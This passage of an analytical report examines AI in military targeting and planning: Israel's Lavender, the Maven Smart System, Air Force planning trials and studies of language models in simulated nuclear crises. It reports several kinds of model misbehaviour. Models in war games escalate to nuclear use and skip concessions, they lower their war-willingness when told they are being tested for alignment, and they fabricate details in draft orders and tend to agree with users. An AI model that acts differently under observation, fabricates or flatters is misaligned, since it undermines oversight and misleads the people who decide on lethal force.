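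Because the staff sampled people already on the list, 90% is a measure of precision, and it already takes the base rate into account. Applied to 37,000 people, it would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked. Lavender could reach that level only by wrongly marking no more than about one in 600 of the other people in Gaza. A system with plenty of data might do that, but there are several reasons to doubt that the figure held for the whole list:

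- The staff checked the list as it stood at one time. If officers later lowered the cut-off, they added people whose ratings were less reliable. Chance is a smaller worry, since a random sample of 400 would give a margin of only about three percentage points either way.
- The check reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also has a civilian side, but B. spoke as though the other 10% were the only ones outside its military wing.
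- The magazine's 2023 report put Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership at about 30,000. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, so the figures fit together only if the list also covered many members of Islamic Jihad, if the estimate was too low, or if the definition of an operative was wider.
- People kept changing phones. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from targets who had given their phone to a son, an older brother or somebody else, and a check in October could not catch a phone that changed hands in November.

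Developers also learn little from strikes that would help them correct such a model, because an intelligence service may never learn that it killed the wrong man. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

### Twenty seconds, then an alert

The sources said that officers checked the identity of junior targets only by listening to the person's voice to make sure it was a man's, because the armed wings have no women. This could rule out a woman whom Lavender had flagged by mistake, but not a civilian man. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers also had to consider the expected harm to civilians before authorising a strike.

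Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One said that in a war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army had to accept the software's margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is serious because grief and anger can distort judgement, but people had chosen Lavender's training examples and its cut-off, and B. himself said they lowered the cut-off under pressure from above.

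Officers then entered names from the list into tracking software such as Where's Daddy?, which followed thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them reached home. The sources said the army preferred to strike homes because it could find people there more easily. The family was often home too when the alert came. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. An alert could be out of date by the time the bomb fell. Abraham reports several cases in which the army bombed a house without the target inside because nobody had checked again.

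Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in the first weeks for each junior operative Lavender had marked. They said it had several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for a battalion or brigade commander. B. recalled that the limit for junior targets fell from 15 to five after a week and later rose again. He said a limit of five often ruled out a strike when the whole family was at home.

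The sources disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. An officer called E. said the army did this only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the general approval to use Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war, and another source said officers added tens of thousands of people to the tracking systems some weeks later, when ground troops were already in Gaza. If E. is right, the army may have attacked only a small part of the list. The 37,000 figure is the number of people marked, and nobody has published how many of them the army struck because they were marked.

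### The army's reply

The army gave its fullest answer in an April 2024 statement to the Guardian, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently, and commanders to weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm. It rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

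Parts of this reply are compatible with what the officers said. The army described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did under pressure in the first weeks, and units can fall short of their orders. A ranked database meant to aid analysts can also become a target list once officers stop checking it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

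The army's denial that it predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with its own earlier descriptions of its work. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science centre, "Colonel Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his staff rank the results and set a threshold, and that people make the final decision. The army's website also described an AI tool that gives the analyst a recommendation, according to a translation quoted by The Washington Times (2024). The stated goal was "a complete match" between that recommendation and the identification a person makes. The analyst and the software could agree and both be wrong, particularly if the analyst sees the recommendation first.

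The army and the officers also contradict each other on civilian deaths. The army said it does not assess them "categorically" when approving individual strikes, while the officers said the same number was allowed for each junior target.

### Later reporting

Early coverage made the evidence look broader than it was. UPI (2024) wrote that the Guardian had confirmed the Lavender report, but +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so both reports drew on the same officers.

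In December 2024, The New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order given on October 7, 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said its forces had followed the law. The report is stronger evidence for the higher of the two limits that Abraham's sources gave, but it does not support their claims about Lavender's accuracy or the 20-second check.

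In February 2025 an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press about several people's profiles in which the only incriminating evidence was a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals". The spreadsheet was a list of at least 1,000 students taking exams. The officer said that those people could have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed the mistake. His account shows that at least some officers read the underlying material, and how weak that material could be.

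The size of the target population is unclear. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that named 47,653 people as active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The army told the Guardian that the article's figures were incorrect. The reporters did not establish how many of the names came from Lavender. But even allowing for Islamic Jihad, the total is more than 50% larger than the 30,000 reported in 2023. Any error rate depends on which count of fighters is right.

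The fullest testimony since then is in a documentary released in September 2026, based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, report that in many cases the target was not in the house that the air force bombed, whereas the 2024 report described several such cases. They also conclude that the killing of civilians was deliberate. The film is only partly new evidence, because they had already published some of the interviews in earlier reports. Kampmark (2026), in *The language of extermination*, reports that the army responded with a document accusing the filmmakers of giving a "distorted, misleading and disingenuous picture" of how it plans and carries out strikes. The army has not released the results of the Lavender sample check or records that link the software's nominations to strikes, so outsiders still cannot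 calculate what share of the people Lavender marked were fighters.

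## Combining data and assigning weapons: Maven and similar systems

Before a list of suspected launchers or fighters leads to strikes, staff must check each entry, choose a weapon and send an order. Until recently, US officers did much of this by copying information from one program into another. The Maven Smart System puts the whole sequence on one map. CSIS reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that the work used to take "eight or nine systems, where humans were literally moving detections left and right".

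### Six functions

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), define an AI decision support system (AI-DSS) by six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface.

Maven ingests data from many sources and links the records that concern the same object. The version used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Linking the data is harder than collecting it. A radar return, a drone image and an intercepted call may all concern one truck, and if the software fails to connect them, staff may think there are three. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. His figures are an insider's impression, but they explain why officers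 wanted the software.

The system uses this store to generate information suited to each user's job. An air defender gets a list of incoming objects and the units that could intercept them, while a corps artillery officer gets likely threats in order of priority, with a suggestion of who should fire. The third function, enable, lets users build their own displays and rearrange the workflow so that steps run one after another or at the same time. Whoever arranges the workflow can therefore decide whether a lawyer sees a target before or after the staff has picked a weapon for it.

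The other three functions turn a decision into action. Maven automates writing and sending orders. It shares information with other headquarters and with allies, filtering it by each reader's clearance. It also connects directly to older military software, so nobody has to retype coordinates.

### One target, from detection to fire order

Suppose the missile truck from the warehouse is now parked in a field within range of American rocket artillery. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, written by a targeting officer in about 2023, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps handles such a target. Together with the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, it gives roughly this sequence:

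1. A satellite passes over, and computer vision models process the image. A box appears around the truck on a map layer that the whole staff can see. Nobody has clicked on anything yet, although people chose which models to run.
2. An image analyst accepts or rejects the detection. Developers use these verdicts to improve the model.
3. Analysts and an artillery intelligence officer compare the truck with three documents that the commander approved in advance. These set out which kinds of target matter most, how accurate and recent the information must be, and how to attack each kind. The staff can drop the truck at this point.
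4. The truck moves to the Target Workbench, a part of Maven where the staff puts targets in order of priority.
5. The software proposes and ranks the units that could strike, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. A user compares them and selects one, which need not be the first.
6. Someone with the authority to order the strike approves or refuses it. Sensitive targets go through a separate review, which the corps completed within two hours in a January 2023 exercise.
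7. After approval, Maven sends the target and the fire order to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), the program through which the US Army and Marine Corps direct their artillery. The soldiers running that program can still question the mission before a crew fires.

In the same exercise, the corps sent targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and passed another target through an air operations centre to a B-52 bomber. The Kentucky National Guard describes a similar process during a deployment in Jordan. Software filtered the data, soldiers checked the result against the commander's objective, and AFATDS then generated the fire mission.

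People can stop the strike on the truck at several points, but the later decisions depend heavily on the first. The officer who approves the strike sees a launcher that an analyst has already accepted, matched with a unit that a colleague has already selected. If the analyst mistook a crane for a launcher, nothing in steps 4 to 7 is designed to reveal the mistake. Moving the work to one system removes copying errors, which can be deadly when they affect coordinates. It may also remove an unplanned safeguard, because each manual transfer put the target in front of another person. The public accounts do not include figures on how often staff reject a detection, choose a lower-ranked unit or refuse a strike, which would show whether staff are making real decisions when they click.

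### What the language model adds

Palantir and Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, announced a partnership in November 2024 to bring Claude to classified networks. Claude then became the language model inside Maven. After a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, the Pentagon was "poised" to move all its classified AI work off the company's models by October 2026, according to *Maven Smart System*, DefenseScoop's page of collected coverage.

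CSIS saw unpublished Palantir documents that describe several tools. One works on documents the user uploads. Another provides assistants that can draw on the organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build functions on a language model without writing code. A policy library helps officers work out which intelligence they may release to allies. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

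Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a larger role for the software. He writes that commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, he writes, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Klare gives no source for these claims. If he is right, the software helps choose what to attack, and its choices are hard to test. Developers can check whether it has correctly identified a truck in an image, but there is no established correct answer to whether a radar station matters more than a communications post.

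The speed claims are also hard to check. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the figures without saying which task was timed.

The Pentagon, now called the Department of War (DOW), has since gone further. Its 2026 press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department says the network does not select or strike targets autonomously, but like a ranked target list, it still narrows what a commander considers.

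### Twenty people for two thousand

The most quoted measure of Maven's value comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). It reports that the 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, widely seen as the most efficient in US history. The corps used roughly 20 people, while the earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

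Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The paper mainly describes how the army and its contractors built the system. It does not say who made the comparison with 2003 or how, and gives no target counts, timings or error rates. Later accounts disagree about the date, with Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco placing the achievement in 2022 and CSIS linking it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. The claim is therefore best read as the judgement of well-placed insiders.

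The work it covers is fairly clear. In the exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, soldiers found possible targets, identified and located them, filtered out the unlawful ones, ranked the rest, assigned them to firing units and fired at practice targets. But the comparison leaves out a good deal:

- The cell of 2003 worked in a real war, against an enemy who hid and moved among civilians.
- The 20 people relied on many others. At least 21 companies took part in building the system, Palantir engineers worked beside the soldiers, and thousands of people had labelled images for the models.
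- The phrase "benefitted from" leaves open how many of the 2,000 did targeting work themselves.
- Matching the earlier cell's performance says little about mistakes unless someone counted them in both cases.

A large reduction in staff is still plausible, because people no longer have to gather and retype data. Even a tenth of the claimed gain would let 20 people do the work of 200. Probasco also reports that operators switched off algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy.

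Army leaders hoped to use the system to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to strike. If all 20 people decided separately and without a break, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The Field Artillery Association article says the corps tested its analysts in June 2023 by feeding them thousands of detections, but it does not report how many they got right.

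### Shortening the 72-hour air cycle

The 72-hour cycle for planned air strikes is long partly because missions compete for the same aircraft, crews and tankers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco set out its stages and what software could do in each:

| Stage | Hours before the day of flying | Main product | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Directive for air operations | Not examined |
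| Target development | 60 to 36 | Prioritised target list | Replace separate spreadsheets with one database |
| Choosing weapons | 48 to 18, together with allocation | Weapons and aircraft for each target | Gather information; experienced people still plan the missions |
| Allocating aircraft | 48 to 18, together with weapons | Master attack plan | Produce a schedule in minutes |
| Writing orders | 18 to 12 | Air tasking order | Draft the orders for people to review |

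The greatest gain would come in allocation, which resembles a parcel company's problem of delivering many packages to many addresses on time with a limited fleet. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think allocation and its review might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18.

Software could also make late changes easier. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying starts. To add a target after that, planners must take aircraft from another mission, which affects that mission's tankers and escorts, and then other missions that share those tankers. One of the two authors saw how much this frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Franks sometimes waited three or four days to hit targets that his staff had already prepared but that had only just become urgent.

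These estimates need some caution. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a system that does not yet exist, and their figure of 12 to 18 hours comes from a 2005 Air Force thesis, though they found that an official manual from 2024 keeps much the same timeline. They also say that AI could speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. The steps add up to 60 hours, but they overlap, so the elapsed time is 48 hours. The comparison with parcel companies is also limited, because those companies do not have to plan for attacks on their vans.

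A faster cycle could give staff more time to examine targets and alternatives, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out. But they also warn that leaders who see software produce a plan in minutes may start to expect judgements at the same speed, from fewer people.

### Why data is the main obstacle

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the US military's main difficulty is getting access to its own data, more than writing the software. In their example, a scheduling program has to send four long-range missiles against a target. It finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles. But only pilots with a particular qualification may fire that missile, and the squadron keeps those records itself, so somebody has to call and ask whether the two pilots are qualified.

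Maven lets artillery units fire faster, so they run out of ammunition sooner, and the reports on what each unit has left are also known for being incomplete and inaccurate. Officers at almost every command the two researchers visited joked that Microsoft Office was their main weapon system.

Orders from above have not yet solved this. A Pentagon review called for common data standards in 2006, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all parts of the department to open up their data. Some of the resistance is reasonable, since the people who maintain a record know its weaknesses and worry that others will misread it. A program that schedules hundreds of flights from an outdated table can spread one clerk's error across the whole plan.

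The gaps in this account concern friendly forces' pilots, trucks, shells and fuel. Filling them would help a staff deliver a weapon on time, but would not help it identify who is inside a building. Outdated information about the target is a separate problem, which appears to have led to the US strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

### From an experiment to 100,000 users

The 18th Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. In May 2024, Albon reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the army had awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to $1.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's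 Maven AI as a core military system*.

NGA's director put the number of active Maven users at 20,000 in May 2025. Pentagon official James Mazol said about 50,000 people were using it by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That roughly fits Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. A service-wide licence for the Marine Corps took effect on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

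Most of this growth is weak evidence of how many people choose targets. The Marine Corps, for instance, has put an app for routine situation reports inside Maven, and Stanley wants to connect the system to supply chains and procurement. But wider use makes it harder for the military to do without Maven or replace it.

In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by September 30, the end of the fiscal year. A program of record is formally approved and has its own place in the budget. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes Feinberg as writing that the change would provide "stable funding". The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

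Training has lagged behind Maven's rollout. In *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (U.S. Army, 2026), the official in charge of the training plan says the army is fielding Maven so fast that it must deliver training as quickly as possible. His centre was developing a standard eight-hour operator course.

### The tempo of the Iran war

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on February 28, 2026. It struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by March 5, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). On April 8 the White House put the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These targets included over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The White House called all of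 them legitimate military targets, but Klare notes that The New York Times and other media reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

Officials have publicly confirmed part of AI's role. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. Central Command had not yet publicly named Maven. Manson told Hendrix that her reporting identified the system as Maven and the language model as Claude. In September, Stanley publicly credited Maven with helping to strike the 13,000 targets. Evidence of Claude's role still comes from journalists' reporting. Officials have not said how many of the targets the software detected, proposed or ranked. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* finds that the degree of human oversight remains unclear.

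It is also unclear how much of the tempo came from AI. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, and RUSI describes that pace as beyond what humans could achieve alone. Cooper made a more modest comparison, saying the operation was nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which would mean that a force without Maven managed more than half as much. CSIS and Cooper may be counting different things, but neither explains how they made the comparison.

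Manson cautions that the first day's total was not necessarily due to AI. Staff can spend weeks before a war preparing targets and moving ships and aircraft into position, so the first day's count depends heavily on how many weapons are within reach. The later weeks are a better test of the software, because staff then have to find new targets and assess old ones during the fighting. The average of 340 a day over 38 days is high, but it also reflects American control of the air and large stocks of munitions. Stanley himself asked in September whether US supply chains could sustain such a pace for months or years.

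### Ukraine, NATO, Britain and China

Ukraine's Delta began as a volunteer project, and the government approved it for use across the armed forces in February 2023. It gathers reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people on the ground and shows them on a shared map, which soldiers can open on an ordinary laptop or tablet. Delta grew out of front-line units' need to share what they saw, while Maven began as an effort to analyse images. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco nevertheless group the two systems together because both combine intelligence from many sources to support decisions, usually about targets.

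NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025. An eight-person team led by two US Army officers has since brought it to full operational capability, according to AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. That status means the alliance considers the system ready for its intended use, but it does not show how well the system works in combat or how 32 countries with different rules of engagement will use a common list of targets.

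Britain announced in 2025 that it would spend more than £1 billion on a "digital targeting web" to link sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. The British Army had already tried a smaller system of this kind, Asgard, with its forces in Estonia. One domestic critic, Overton (2026), raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties in *Autonomous military targeting*, and faults the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, Britain would struggle to tell whether faster targeting had made its strikes more or less accurate.

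Much less is public about China. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco refer to Chinese experiments with decision support at the tactical and strategic levels, but do not describe a system in use. In October 2026 the Chinese military's news site, 中国军网, published an article titled *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("US military uses the Maven system to drive intelligent transformation"). The article is evidence of Chinese military interest in Maven, but outsiders cannot infer from it whether Chinese officers have a comparable system or who has to approve its recommendations.

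## Language models as planners and advisers

Once a commander has a list of targets, staff must still plan the operation, including which units move, when, and what stays in reserve. They call each possible plan a course of action and normally compare several before the commander picks one. Writing these plans takes hours, and language models write quickly, so armed forces have begun to test them as planners. Researchers have also tested what the models advise about whether to fight at all.

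### From the commander's intent to a draft plan

Suppose a commander wants to stop missile attacks on a port within three days and keep the coast road open for refugees. In military doctrine, a statement of these goals is known as the commander's intent. A planner types it into the prompt, which is the text the language model works from, and adds details of the situation, such as where each unit is, how much fuel it has and what the enemy probably has.

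The model's training data does not include this morning's reports, so a search program supplies them. It cuts manuals, orders and reports into short passages, finds those closest in meaning to the task and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its answer a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different plans. Planners usually ask for several options, such as an air strike, a raid or a block on the roads out of the missile store. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, a research system that roughly follows this pattern. The user enters the mission as text or an image, and the system returns within seconds options that take account of doctrine.

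Ordinary software can check these written options against distances, fuel and weapon ranges, or run each one through a simulation in which an enemy fights back. *IFPV* (2026) combines a group of planning agents with such a simulation. It raised mission success by 19.4% over a single model that wrote its plan in one step. Plans written that way often include actions that units cannot carry out. The gain depends on how accurate the simulation is. If it leaves out mud, for example, a route across a flooded field can pass the test. The staff then compares the remaining options, and the commander chooses one, changes it or rejects them all.

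### Where the drafts go wrong

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, three captains from a brigade of the US 101st Airborne Division describe using AI in their headquarters. During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, their lead planner talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes while a tool transcribed him. Half an hour later the staff had a first draft of the brigade's order in the correct format. The brigade wrote three complete orders this way, each in about 23 hours, which the captains say is much faster than most brigades manage.

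The captains report that the tools also made things up. The drafts contained wrong unit names, phase lines out of sequence, travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes, and plausible names for control measures (the lines and points that coordinate movement on a map) that did not exist in the original order. Any of these errors could have led one unit to fire on another. The section chiefs caught them because they refused to trust the drafts, but the captains do not say how many errors there were or how long people spent looking for them, so the time saved may be smaller than it appears.

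Errors like these are hard to see because the model reproduces the format of an order so well. Every paragraph is in place, with a unit, a route and a time, even if no step in the process checked whether the bridge on that route can carry a tank.

Models also tend to agree with the person asking, partly because developers train them on ratings from people, who often prefer agreement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that a system might understate civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. They base this on laboratory behaviour, not on a known case from an operation. The brigade partly remedied the problem by asking for criticism instead of approval. Its executive officer had a tool write awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery schedule if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

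The brigade's planner, commander and operations officer worked out courses of action by hand at a map and did not let AI write them. They never tried the alternative, so this was a choice, although the captains call it the most important finding of the exercise. The US Air Force has tried having AI write courses of action.

### The DASH trials

In 2025, the second trial in the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series had human staff and AI tools match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. The staff produced three options in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The AI tools were therefore about 400 times as fast per option. But some of their options would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. For example, some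 options used infrared-guided weapons but did not properly account for the weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Companies had only two weeks to write the software.

The official account, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable and says the software was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. It says 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. At about 300 solutions per problem, roughly 90 would be invalid at the 70% rate and 30 at 90%. No officer can read 300 options in a crisis, so software would also have to rank them, and its ranking would determine which ones people checked.

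The figures that people now quote come from the third trial, held in Las Vegas in September 2025. Seven teams of developers brought tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base. Henley reports for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were 97% "viable and tactically valid", against 48% for the human plans. The software took under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people.

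This compares the best of several tools with the typical human result, and the Air Force has not given the other tools' scores or explained how it judged viability. The trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave participants unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everybody received about 20 pages of briefing, and under pressure people forgot material that the best software retained. But the company behind the winning tool had first reworked every spreadsheet and translated all the narrative text so its software could use them, and a staff in the middle of a war may not have time for that.

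Weather had caused trouble in the second trial, but the third did not properly test its effects. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use and that drafting options was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The trial is good evidence that software can hold a well-prepared briefing in memory and combine its parts quickly, but much weaker evidence that it plans better than experienced staff working on familiar problems.

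A further trial in May 2026 measured runs with and without the companies' software. This design is more useful than a race between people and machines because it is closer to the choice a real headquarters faces. The Air Force's article on the trial, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no scores but says the service wants to move successful tools to classified networks.

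### Simulated crises

The DASH tools' task was to work out how to fight. Advice on whether to fight, or how far to escalate, is harder to judge because it depends on tasks such as reading an adversary's intentions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) includes this among the tasks that need human insight and empathy.

The early experiments appeared in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) and *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). Three later studies tested newer models: *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) and *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026).

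| Study | Models | Task | Amount of data | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat, and GPT-4 without safety training | Run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days | 150 games | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | Advise the US president in a clash with China near Taiwan | 80 games for each set-up | 214 experts in 48 teams |
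| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Lead one of two nuclear powers in a crisis | 21 games, 329 turns | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Choose a response in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios | About 380,000 answers | None |
| Chupilkin | Twenty, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | Rate willingness to start a war, given five forecasts | 12,800 answers | None |

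In Rivera and colleagues' games, the models tended to build up their armed forces, and violence rose in sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. Nuclear attacks were rare. In the scenario that began without a conflict, they made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, none of GPT-4's or Claude 2's, and about 7% of those taken by a version of GPT-4 without safety training. These models are now obsolete, but the comparison still shows that training can greatly affect how often a model launches nuclear attacks in such games.

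Only Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the two more capable models behaved less like the experts. Both were also more willing than the experts to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. When the models were asked to simulate a team's discussion, the simulated advisers hardly disagreed, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A staff that used such a simulation to test its own thinking would miss the arguments through which real colleagues find each other's mistakes.

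Payne's results are the most alarming. Tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of his games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, though in two of those cases the game's random "accidents" had raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario's other details. The instructions also encouraged risk, and in one scenario the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again.

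In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation, which looks like the opposite of Payne's result. Part of the gap comes from counting games rather than individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of a nuclear strike, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98^31) would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably reflects Payne's instructions and the fact that opponents in his games struck back. Nuclear threats were more common than nuclear use in the benchmark, and the two together ranged from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

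The models' advice in the same benchmark was also inconsistent. The researchers put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%), though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. A more consistent model is not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

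Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects on a model's recommendations. Chupilkin added one sentence to half of his prompts, telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Willingness to start a war fell in all 20 models, from an average of 20.7 to 7.3 on a scale of 100. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 models without the sentence, but with it civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12, mainly because success and public support counted for less. If a ministry's prompt mentions a safety test, the results may therefore not show how the model will behave when officers use it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same crisis, changing only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

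### What a game shows about a real staff

An officer could fairly object that these tests don't resemble work in a headquarters. The models mostly played national leaders and chose from a fixed menu, with no lawyer or ally to contradict them and no lives at stake. A military tool also has its own instructions and documents, and Jensen and colleagues accept that it may behave differently from the model alone and needs separate tests. The menus also distort the results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 40 of 136 answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

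Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear use, so the practical worry is about advice. Suppose a minister asks an assistant for five responses to a border clash and receives four military ones and a protest note. She picks the mildest military option and believes she has shown restraint. The list left out talks through a neutral embassy, and nothing on her screen shows the omission. The system has framed her decision without making it, as a ranked target list does. Rivera and colleagues warn that people may come to follow such advice with little thought, a form of automation bias. The models Payne tested passed over concessions that were available to them, which makes the worry more concrete, but he did not test whether they would leave concessions off a list written for somebody else.

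The officer is right that the models' 95% rate of proposing nuclear strikes in Payne's games is no reason to expect the same rate from a staff assistant in real crises. The instability of the models' answers is harder to dismiss, because real staffs also ask the same question twice, in different words and close to a deadline. They have no reason to expect steadier answers until someone has tested their own system for consistency.

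### What armed forces have deployed

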